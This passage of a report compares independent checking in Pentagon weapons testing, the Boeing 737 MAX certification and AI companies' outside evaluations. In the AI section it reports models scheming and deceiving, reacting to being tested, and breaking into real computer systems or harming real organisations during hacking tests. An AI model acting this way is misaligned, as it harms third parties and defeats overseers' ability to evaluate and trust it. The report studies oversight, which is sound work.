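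The office also lost familiarity with the weapons in less obvious ways. A nonprofit contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, manages the Pentagon's raw test data, so when its work stopped, action officers had trouble getting the data for about two months. The office had depended on an outside organization for this data, under a contract the Secretary could suspend. The reorganization also closed a directorate that handled policy and emerging technologies, a category that would normally include AI.

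The rank of the office's deputy directors also mattered. They had belonged to the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the civil service, which put them roughly level with a two-star general, according to Military Times. The reorganization eliminated their posts and gave their duties to lower-ranking action officers. The auditors found that the deputies had helped the office stand up to the military leaders of weapons programs and had kept it running steadily when administrations changed.

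The military services may also be able to avoid the office. The Pentagon has a faster procedure for fielding some new weapons, the "middle tier of acquisition", and the law does not explicitly put programs that use it under the director's oversight. As of February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such programs, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more. Action officers worried that the services could use the procedure to avoid operational and live-fire testing. The auditors did not report that any service had done so, but requiring independent testing under one procedure gives program managers a reason to choose another.

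### Delay, publicity and the budget

The Pentagon can speed up weapons programs without cutting testers. In December 2025, GAO recommended that it involve testers in planning from the start and test in repeated rounds during development. This advice fits the Air Force's much older experience with software checkers. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had not addressed any of them, according to the letter from members of the armed services committees.

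The testers' findings have also become harder for the public to see. On July 30, 2026, the office removed links to 25 years of its annual reports, according to Project On Government Oversight's *POGO Preserves Hidden DOT&E Operational Testing Documents*. The Pentagon called this a security measure, but the reports were unclassified, and in mid-August anyone who knew the addresses could still open them on its website. The law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified annual report with no restrictions on sharing.

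Congress has tried to protect the office's funding. In December 2025, it amended the U.S. Code to require the Secretary of Defense to request enough money for the director to do the job. It also told the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected testing, but by May 2026 the office had missed that deadline. The amendment lets the Secretary judge how much is enough. Congress can appropriate more than the Secretary requests, but a Secretary can quickly remove the staff the money was meant to pay for, as happened with the 2025 order.

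## Boeing 737 MAX: a hazard rated too low

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. On both flights, false readings from a sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had rated unwanted activation of that software in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two steps below "catastrophic". In commercial aviation, such ratings determine how much checking a system gets and who does it, so an error in the rating affects all the later checks.

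### From hazard class to independent checks

Aircraft manufacturers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they ask how each function could fail and classify the effects. Under ARP4754A, an industry practice that Boeing chose to follow for the MAX, they use the hazard class to assign a development assurance level from A to E. For software, the level determines how many objectives developers must meet under DO-178C, a standard from the aviation body RTCA, and how many of those they must meet "with independence".

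| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that require independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Moving from level A to level C removes only 9 objectives, but it removes the independence requirement from 25 of the 30 that had it at level A. One of the 9 requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Level C still requires tests to execute every statement in the code.

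DO-178C defines independence less strictly than IEEE 1012 does. For most of these objectives, it requires only that someone other than the author, or a suitable tool, check the work. The checker can have the same manager and budget as the author.

The hazard class also affects the hardware. Under guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, no single component failure should cause a catastrophe. A lower class permits simpler equipment, which mattered a great deal for the MAX.

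### One sensor and several ratings

The MAX's engines are larger than its predecessor's and tended to pitch the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which countered this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes the original version of MCAS in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It acted if either of the two angle-of-attack sensors gave a high enough reading. Pilots could stop it with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, it started again five seconds later.

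Boeing rated the loss of MCAS as a minor hazard and its unwanted activation in normal flight as a major one. That major rating covered what happened in the two accidents, but Boeing did not consider the hazard serious enough to require a second sensor as a cross-check.

Boeing also identified a "hazardous" MCAS failure and had to show that its probability was no more than one in 10 million. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), Boeing reached this figure partly by assuming that the aircraft would spend only one-thousandth of its time in the relevant part of its flight range. The system itself could then fail 1,000 times as often as the requirement suggests. The reviewers, who came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, believed the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests. IEEE's matrix makes a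 similar allowance for rare operating states, so it could be misused in the same way.

### The four-second assumption

The "major" rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly notice the stabilizer moving and correct it without needing exceptional skill or strength.

FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second for a pilot to recognize a malfunction and three more to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to design aircraft on the assumption that airline pilots would also respond within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so an unwanted activation would move it just over 1 degree in that time, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

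The reviewers found no studies supporting the guidance. The three-second figure dated back decades, to a time when crews constantly watched their autopilots. Test pilots also know which malfunction is coming, while airline pilots on a routine flight don't expect one. A NASA study found that working airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance assumes, even when they expected the event. But manufacturers had to justify their assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so Boeing could use the standard figure without justifying it.

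Boeing had some contrary evidence of its own. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing's internal documents put a typical reaction at about four seconds but repeatedly noted the slow one. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes this evidence and reports that Boeing never gave the result to the FAA, though no rule required it to. The test shows that a few seconds' difference in a pilot's reaction could make the same failure catastrophic rather than major, although one slow response doesn't show how most pilots would react.

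The simulator tests behind the rating also made the problem easier to recognize than it would be in flight. Boeing moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, but did not simulate the bad sensor reading that might trigger MCAS. A bad reading would also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts about conflicting airspeeds and altitudes, but the test pilots experienced none of these distractions.

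Three airline crews faced the full combination:

- **The Lion Air flight before the accident**: MCAS activated several times before the captain cut electrical power to the stabilizer. A third pilot, who was riding in the cockpit, had recognized the problem. The crew landed safely.
- **Lion Air flight 610**: a different crew in the same aircraft countered more than 20 activations but did not fully counter the last few.
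- **Ethiopian Airlines flight 302**: the crew cut the power, but the nose was still trimmed downward and the pilots had to keep pulling back. Flight data suggest that they later restored the power, after which MCAS activated again.

Each crew responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described a gap between those assumptions and the experience of crews who faced "multiple alarms and alerts at the same time".

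The pilots also knew less about the system than the rating implied. In March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew's operations manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing's then chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, later told Congress that the company wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft without teaching them system details. But Boeing was relying on those pilots as the main protection against an MCAS failure. Indonesia's final accident report noted that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake it for the speed trim system, an older function that also moves the stabilizer, but more slowly.

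### More authority, the same rating

MCAS originally worked only at high speeds and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Senior managers approved the redesign on the same day that Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the manual. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that the FAA official who approved that request did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot who made the request knew.

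The change made the pilots' reaction time much more important. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would have reached its original limit in a little over two seconds, less than the four seconds pilots were assumed to need to respond. With the new limit, it could run for about nine seconds, so a slow response could leave the aircraft much further out of trim.

According to the NTSB, pilots evaluated the revised MCAS in a motion simulator, and Boeing concluded that the hazard class had not changed. But its written safety analysis still covered revision C of the MCAS requirements, which included only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. Boeing had considered high speeds the critical case and saw no need to update the analysis. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after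 revision C. Under IEEE 1012, checkers are supposed to review levels throughout development.

Boeing also judged that several unwanted activations would be no worse than one, because it expected the crew to retrim the aircraft each time. It therefore relied on the same assumption about pilots both to rate a single activation and to dismiss the added risk of repeated ones.

In another analysis, Boeing examined failures of the angle-of-attack sensors, but only the worst combination, with no reading on one side and a false reading on the other. Boeing had already classed that combination as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. It therefore missed that a single false reading had become far more dangerous.

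The certification rules made this gap easier to miss. The FAA approved the MAX as a new version of a design it had first certified in 1967, and for such aircraft the rules focus on what has changed and what the change affects. The sensors had not changed, and adding MCAS did not affect them. The sensors did affect MCAS, but the rules did not cover the effects of unchanged parts on new ones.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

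US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified private individuals and companies. At Boeing, selected employees reviewed the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. The Boeing unit that did this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. That office also oversaw Boeing's other airliners, and some of its engineers had little certification experience.

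At first, the FAA delegated approval of about 40 percent of the MAX's certification plans. By November 2016, Boeing was responsible for 79 of the 91 plans. The FAA initially kept approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated one in December 2016 and the other in January 2017. In January, it rejected Boeing's draft because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

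Even the documents that the FAA reviewed itself gave it an incomplete picture. Boeing described MCAS in pieces across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design, while Boeing kept important assumptions in internal records. In much of its remaining work, the FAA therefore reviewed conclusions without seeing the basis for them.

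In December 2015, a Boeing employee authorized to represent the FAA asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, he raised concerns about MCAS repeatedly countering the pilot. Boeing told the House committee that its technical experts and pilots had considered repeated activation and decided that crews could manage it with well-understood techniques. The committee found that the employee's concerns never reached the FAA.

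Employees in this role had reasons to keep concerns inside the company. After interviewing them, the FAA office formally found undue pressure and required Boeing to correct it. Under Boeing's procedures, they also had to try to resolve difficulties internally first. They could contact the FAA directly only on limited technical matters, and they had to give the company a summary of the conversation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review suggested that conflicting priorities might explain the pressure. The review did not establish that anyone was pressured to keep the "major" rating, but employees who worry about reprisals would find it hard to challenge a rating that keeps a program on schedule.

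### Where the accounts differ

Boeing denies hiding MCAS. Its lawyers wrote to the House committee in September 2020 that employees had repeatedly identified the system to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, by name and as "new". The company also maintained that it had told the FAA it was extending MCAS to low speeds, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded system in flight tests.

The committee's staff accepted that Boeing had disclosed the system but objected to how the company described it. According to minutes from 2013, Boeing employees worried that emphasizing MCAS as a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact". They planned to present it outside the company as an addition to the speed trim system, and an employee authorized to act for the FAA agreed. Boeing countered that the team had decided to keep using the name MCAS. This is compatible with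 the committee's account, since the team planned to use that name internally.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote this report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But its main technical findings match those of the international reviewers, who also found that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough to assess it independently.

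The FAA's draft review after the first crash found gaps in the information from Boeing but no rule violations. The international reviewers also concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for approving a new version of an existing aircraft. But a manufacturer could follow those rules while relying on a reaction time that nobody had validated, so compliance doesn't show that the rating was right. The FAA (2022) later listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of MCAS's authority as safety issues.

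### What the 2020 law changed

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but restricted it. For critical design features of airliners, the FAA must now review and validate the assumptions about human behavior before it delegates the safety assessment. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can control the aircraft without a pilot's command. The act also directed the FAA to require that safety assessments use realistic pilot response times and be updated after significant design changes.

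The act also requires the FAA to individually approve the company employees who act on its behalf, protects their contact with FAA staff, and prohibits managers from interfering with their work. The manufacturer still pays these employees, so the law does more to make them independent of managers than to make them financially independent.

The requirement to validate assumptions addresses the MAX's problem most directly. Stricter code testing alone would probably not have prevented the accidents, because MCAS responded to the false readings as its designers had specified. The mistake was assuming that pilots would cope. The independence requirements in DO-178C apply to software work that begins after someone else has set the software's level.

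The Joint Authorities Technical Review could not identify any independent group at Boeing that coordinated the safety analysis. Each team assessed the safety of the system it had designed. The reviewers recommended that manufacturers have safety staff who are independent of the designers and have the authority to influence the design. They also wanted the FAA to examine hazard assessments early and question their assumptions. They believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would likely have led to a safer design. Hazard classifications therefore need independent review at least as much as tests do, and they need it while the design can still change.

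## AI companies: capability thresholds and the outside testers they admit

AI companies rate the danger of their own models, as Boeing rated the hazard of its own software. They use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company's policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI lab) all have such thresholds, and all three let some outsiders test their models. But when a model crosses a threshold, the company usually strengthens its safeguards and rarely brings in more independent testers.

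### What a threshold triggers

The policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI's text is the oldest, but in May 2026 the company still called the framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
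|---|---|---|---|
| **Abilities with thresholds** | Helping to make known biological or chemical weapons; helping to make novel ones; sabotage by AI with unintended goals; automating research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research and unintended goals |
| **What crossing one triggers** | Safeguards, security work or published risk analysis, depending on the threshold | Safeguards before release, and during development at the highest level | Security measures and safeguards on use |
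| **When outsiders take part** | Required only if a model can automate AI research and the public risk report omits important information | If OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available | "Where required or appropriate" |

Anthropic defines its two biology thresholds by the people a model could help. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist to develop a novel weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. There may be only hundreds of such specialists. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, but it puts safeguards against them on its public models.

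Early versions of Anthropic's policy resembled IEEE's table of required tasks, but listed safeguards instead of checks. Each "AI Safety Level" came with required protections, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now considers a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid." It recommends instead that developers make a strong argument that the risk is contained, which is close to asking for a safety case.

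That argument is a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" such recommendations "unilaterally" because a careful company that paused alone might fall behind less careful ones. It still promises to delay its most capable models in a few situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

Only one of Anthropic's four capability thresholds can trigger a mandatory external review. The company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. At least one external organization must review the full report if a covered model can automate AI research and the public version of the report omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Crossing the higher biology threshold doesn't trigger a review, regardless of how many people a resulting weapon could kill. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose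 members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its board, can also request an external review.

These reviewers have better terms than Intermetrics had on the Shuttle. Their organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, its reviewers can't have close personal ties to anyone there, and the Trust must approve the choice. Reviewers see nearly everything and may publish their criticism if they leave out confidential details. But Anthropic sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board, usually after the chief executive and another senior official have approved it. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment, by which time the model may have been on sale for weeks. The Pentagon's test director can't veto a weapon either, but the Pentagon has to wait for the director's report.

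OpenAI grades each dangerous ability as High or Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its forthcoming Astra model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, and disclosure that fast is unusual in any industry.

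OpenAI's framework also allows for deeper testing, since it combines quick automated tests with slower investigations that check their results. The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found that the sections on safeguards generally don't set how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Google DeepMind (2025) says its framework addresses risks "in proportion to their severity". It applies this principle to governance and mitigation, reserving the strictest measures for "Critical Capability Levels". In April 2026, the company added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains and a new section on governance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of that update, calls it an improvement but says the governance section is thin and the framework "still relies on internal judgment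 with limited ...". Google DeepMind promises to involve external parties where "required or appropriate", which leaves most of the decision with Google.

All three frameworks reverse the order in IEEE 1012, where the rating comes first and determines how deeply engineers check. An AI company has to test a model to find out whether the model has crossed a threshold, so the depth of the testing affects the rating. If the testing is too shallow, the company may conclude that the model is below the threshold and see no reason to test more thoroughly.

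Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in a review of its first year under the policy that some of its evaluations had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it had probably not underestimated its models by much as a result.

### The November decision on Claude Mythos 5.2

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while organizations doing biomedical or cybersecurity research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its higher biology threshold.

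The judgment had been getting harder for months. In June, Anthropic called the same decision about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic held its judgment "with some uncertainty". The company had also revised the threshold's definition in late May to "better track the threat model of concern". There may have been good reasons for the change, but it means that the company being evaluated also defines the threshold.

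Anthropic published its evidence in the model's system card, the report on tests and safeguards that accompanies a release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main biology results. Participants used the model on a task about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. Graders scored the participants' reports.

Some results suggest that Mythos 5.2 is very useful. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

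Other results explain why Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2. No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, including the best one, from a team of bacteriophage experts. The model cited loosely relevant papers and mistook small variations on existing work for new ideas. Anthropic concluded that the model was good at reviewing literature and analyzing data but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Since CB-2 concerns replacing a leading specialist, poor judgment is a sensible reason to think the model falls short.

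These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The 15 days is an estimate, because nobody did the work without the model. The teams also had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to its products and tools, not necessarily to the model, so a team with better software might have written a more feasible plan with the same model. The low scores also show only what these teams failed to do in the time they had.

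Anthropic made the decision itself, and its policy did not require outside review. The nonprofit METR tested the model before release, but only on how well it could do AI research (METR, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who regularly reviews system cards, read the published evidence after the release and agreed that the model had probably not crossed the biology threshold.

He was much less satisfied with the method. Anthropic reported higher numbers than before and judged that they were not high enough, but did not explain what number would be. He also expected that someone would eventually find a way around the weaknesses that hold these models back, and that a model would then bring a step change. "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance," he wrote.

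This doubt is hard to dismiss because Anthropic's case depends on the model's poor judgment, and nobody knows how gradually that weakness will disappear. Repeating a test on each new model can track steady progress, but it is little help in predicting the next jump. The jump could even come after testing ends, if users find a better way to work with a model that is already on sale.

If Anthropic fixed a passing score in advance, outsiders could check whether it had kept to it, which would answer part of the objection. Anthropic gave up prespecified tests in October 2024. It argued that they might miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often. These are reasonable points, but a company can update its tests and still announce before each round which result would change its mind.

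For a model above CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, and to send policymakers recommendations on detecting the most worrying threats. It does not plan to test such a model more deeply or bring in more independent testers.

Mowshowitz disagreed outright with another judgment in the same system card, that the model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of a slightly different quantity. Since July, the company has counted only a doubling over the earlier pace of progress, so the threshold is not met if AI doubles the pace but progress would otherwise have halved. The same threshold can make outside review compulsory, so when Anthropic interprets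 it, the company is deciding whether it has to let reviewers in.

### What METR could see

Anthropic has voluntarily given METR access, on terms that changed considerably during 2026. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model did so well that METR could not use those tasks to set an upper limit on its abilities, and METR relied partly on information from Anthropic to conclude that progress was roughly on trend.

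By September, METR had come to rely mainly on the company's information. METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 primarily on Anthropic's scores from 212 benchmarks, the company's answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one of its employees, and what METR knew about earlier models. It supplemented this evidence with its own tests over 10 business days. In its summary for Claude Opus 5.5 later that month, METR (2026) cautioned that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance" with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Readers who see an outside evaluation in a system card could easily assume that it was meant to verify compliance.

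Anthropic can also review and edit METR's drafts of these summaries before METR signs off on the final version. Anthropic had more power over a review of part of its August Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that the company could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But reviewers who expect to need permission may write more cautiously, even if the company never uses its veto.

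In October 2026, Anthropic started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promised that METR would publish its results. It also set conditions for independence, including that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic named the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as other evaluators. Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic, but it has a commercial reason to judge Claude favorably because the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to sell Claude to large companies.

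METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major result of the new access, drew on a large amount of internal evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. The public therefore has to trust METR on much of the evidence, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic.

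Preparing to share transcripts with an outside tester has already led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the company reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it noticed a set that the search had overlooked and found a fourth incident among them, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The Air Force had noticed the same effect with its independent software teams.

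OpenAI reviewed one of METR's reports on its models before publication. METR staff member Lucas Sato wrote that the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. He considered the review reasonable for a public document that was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". In October 2026, METR reported that outsiders with deep access had found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI widened its coverage.

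### Government testers and Apollo Research

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models from several companies with their consent. It chooses its own tests and publishes its own reports. In one of its hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left the internet connected, which was its normal practice at the time. It published its report in August, more than two months before Anthropic's analysis, even though the report reflected badly on the institute's methods as well as on the model.

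The US government's testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the center's predecessor access to major new models before and after release. Taxpayers fund the center, as they do the British institute, but the department's job is to promote American business.

Apollo Research, a London organization, looks for models that deceive people or secretly pursue their own goals. In 2025, it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release that version because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published the advice in the system card for the finished model. Early in 2026, Apollo examined Claude Opus 4.6 shortly before its release but gave no formal assessment. The model often remarked that it was being tested, so Apollo would have needed much longer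 experiments to learn anything useful. Apollo was honest to decline to give an assessment, but Anthropic released the model without one.

The main terms are as follows:

| Tester | Access | Time | Who chooses the tests | Publication | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UK AI Security Institute** | Models before and after release, sometimes without safeguards | Varies | The institute | Publishes its own reports | UK government |
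| **US Center for AI Standards and Innovation** | Models before and after release | Varies | The center | Publishes some results | US government |
| **METR's short tests for Anthropic** | The model, plus information from Anthropic | 10 business days for two models in September 2026 | METR, on the subject of AI research | Anthropic can edit; METR signs off | Unpaid |
| **METR's team inside Anthropic** | Similar to an employee's | Began in October 2026 | METR, using Anthropic's internal evidence | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact, and METR can reveal that it did | No equity in Anthropic or financial dependence on it |
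| **Apollo Research** | Early versions of models | Sometimes too short for a verdict | Apollo | Summaries in system cards, and its own papers | Not generally disclosed |

Measured against the three kinds of independence, they come out roughly like this:

| Tester | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UK AI Security Institute** | Strong | Partial | Strong |
| **US Center for AI Standards and Innovation** | Strong | Partial | Strong |
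| **METR's short tests** | Partial | Weak | Strong |
| **METR's team inside Anthropic** | Partial | Partial | Fairly strong |
| **Apollo Research** | Strong | Partial | Unclear |

The managerial column is the weakest because the companies control access. None of these testers reports to a manager at an AI company, but the company usually decides which version of a model they get, when they get it and how long they can keep it. Even the government bodies mostly depend on cooperation that a company could withdraw. Under IEEE's test, the checkers must choose what to examine and when, and a tester who has 10 days with one version can't really choose either.

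METR's short tests get a lower technical rating because so much of the evidence came from the developer. The team inside Anthropic can examine the original records instead of asking about them, which is a big improvement, but it still learns about the company's systems largely from the company's own staff and data.

The outside testers' ratings for financial independence look better than those of the Shuttle's checkers, who were paid by the program they were checking. Testers who refuse payment avoid that problem, but they still have a reason to stay on good terms with developers, because they need companies to keep giving them unreleased models. In its policy, Anthropic warns against reviewers whose "revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on" continued work with AI companies. Unpaid testers also need funding from elsewhere, and NASA's program showed that an independent budget can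 still be too small for the job.

### A benchmark with an undisclosed funder

Financial ties matter even outside pre-release evaluations. In November 2024, the research organization Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Leading models could solve less than 2 percent of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25 percent. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

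OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI that these would not be used for training, and that it was holding back a separate set of problems to check for this. Some of the mathematicians who had written the problems learned about OpenAI's role only after the announcement. Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder for permission to tell the mathematicians sooner.

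There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3 and, despite its funding from OpenAI, reported a score of only about 10 percent. That version differed from the December one and used less computing power, so the lower score doesn't prove that the earlier score was wrong.

The harm was that people couldn't judge how far to trust the score, because for several weeks they didn't know who had paid for an apparently independent benchmark. Epoch had considerable technical independence, since it built the problems and could check the answers, but the company with the most to gain from a high score had paid for the test and could read most of the questions. Disclosure would have told readers that Epoch wasn't financially independent, though it wouldn't have changed that. It takes almost no effort and ought to be the minimum for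 any evaluation.

### Separate programs, shared mistakes

Technical independence depends on the assumption that people who work separately make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of this assumption in 1986. They gave the same specification to students at two American universities, who wrote 27 programs without working together. Each program had to process radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

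Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million randomly generated inputs. Six never failed, and 23 were right at least 99.9 percent of the time. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 125 expected if their failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Students who had not copied from one another still went wrong in the same places, sometimes by making different errors, because some parts of the problem were harder than others. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one program, and students may be more alike than professional engineers. Most failures affected only one of the programs, so a second program would still have exposed them, but the experiment shows that it is dangerous to assume that two separate checks fail independently. If two checkers each miss 1 error in 100, together they may miss more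 than 1 in 10,000.

Evaluators of AI often use one model to grade another because people can't read millions of transcripts. For the Mythos 5.2 system card, for example, a judge model scored transcripts from an automated audit on whether Mythos had recognized that it was being tested and let this affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of the transcripts scored 6 or higher out of 10, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. A judge and a model from the same developer probably learned from much of the same data and may have the same blind spots. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned AI. Claude might find real errors, but its review should not count as independent.

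Using a judge from another company helps, though perhaps less than hoped. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Training on much of the same internet text may be part of the reason.

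Shared tools can cause the same problem. The four break-ins Anthropic investigated all happened during tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic could have run any number of that partner's tests without learning that the models were online.

Evaluators can test a judge model before using it, as IEEE does with most shared tools. They can give it transcripts with planted violations, have people grade a random sample without seeing its scores, and publish its error rate. They should also check which cases it got wrong, because a judge that is right 99 percent of the time is of little use if its errors are the deceptions that the tested model is best at.

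## AI Assurance Levels: a proposed scale for audits of AI companies

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. Audits vary widely in rigor. When an AI company reports that outsiders have tested its model, the testers may have had ten days or several months, and they may have examined the company's records or relied on what it told them.

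Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier AI companies. It had raised $7.5 million by its launch, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in information about AI risks, and some current and former employees of frontier AI companies.

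### Why audit the company?

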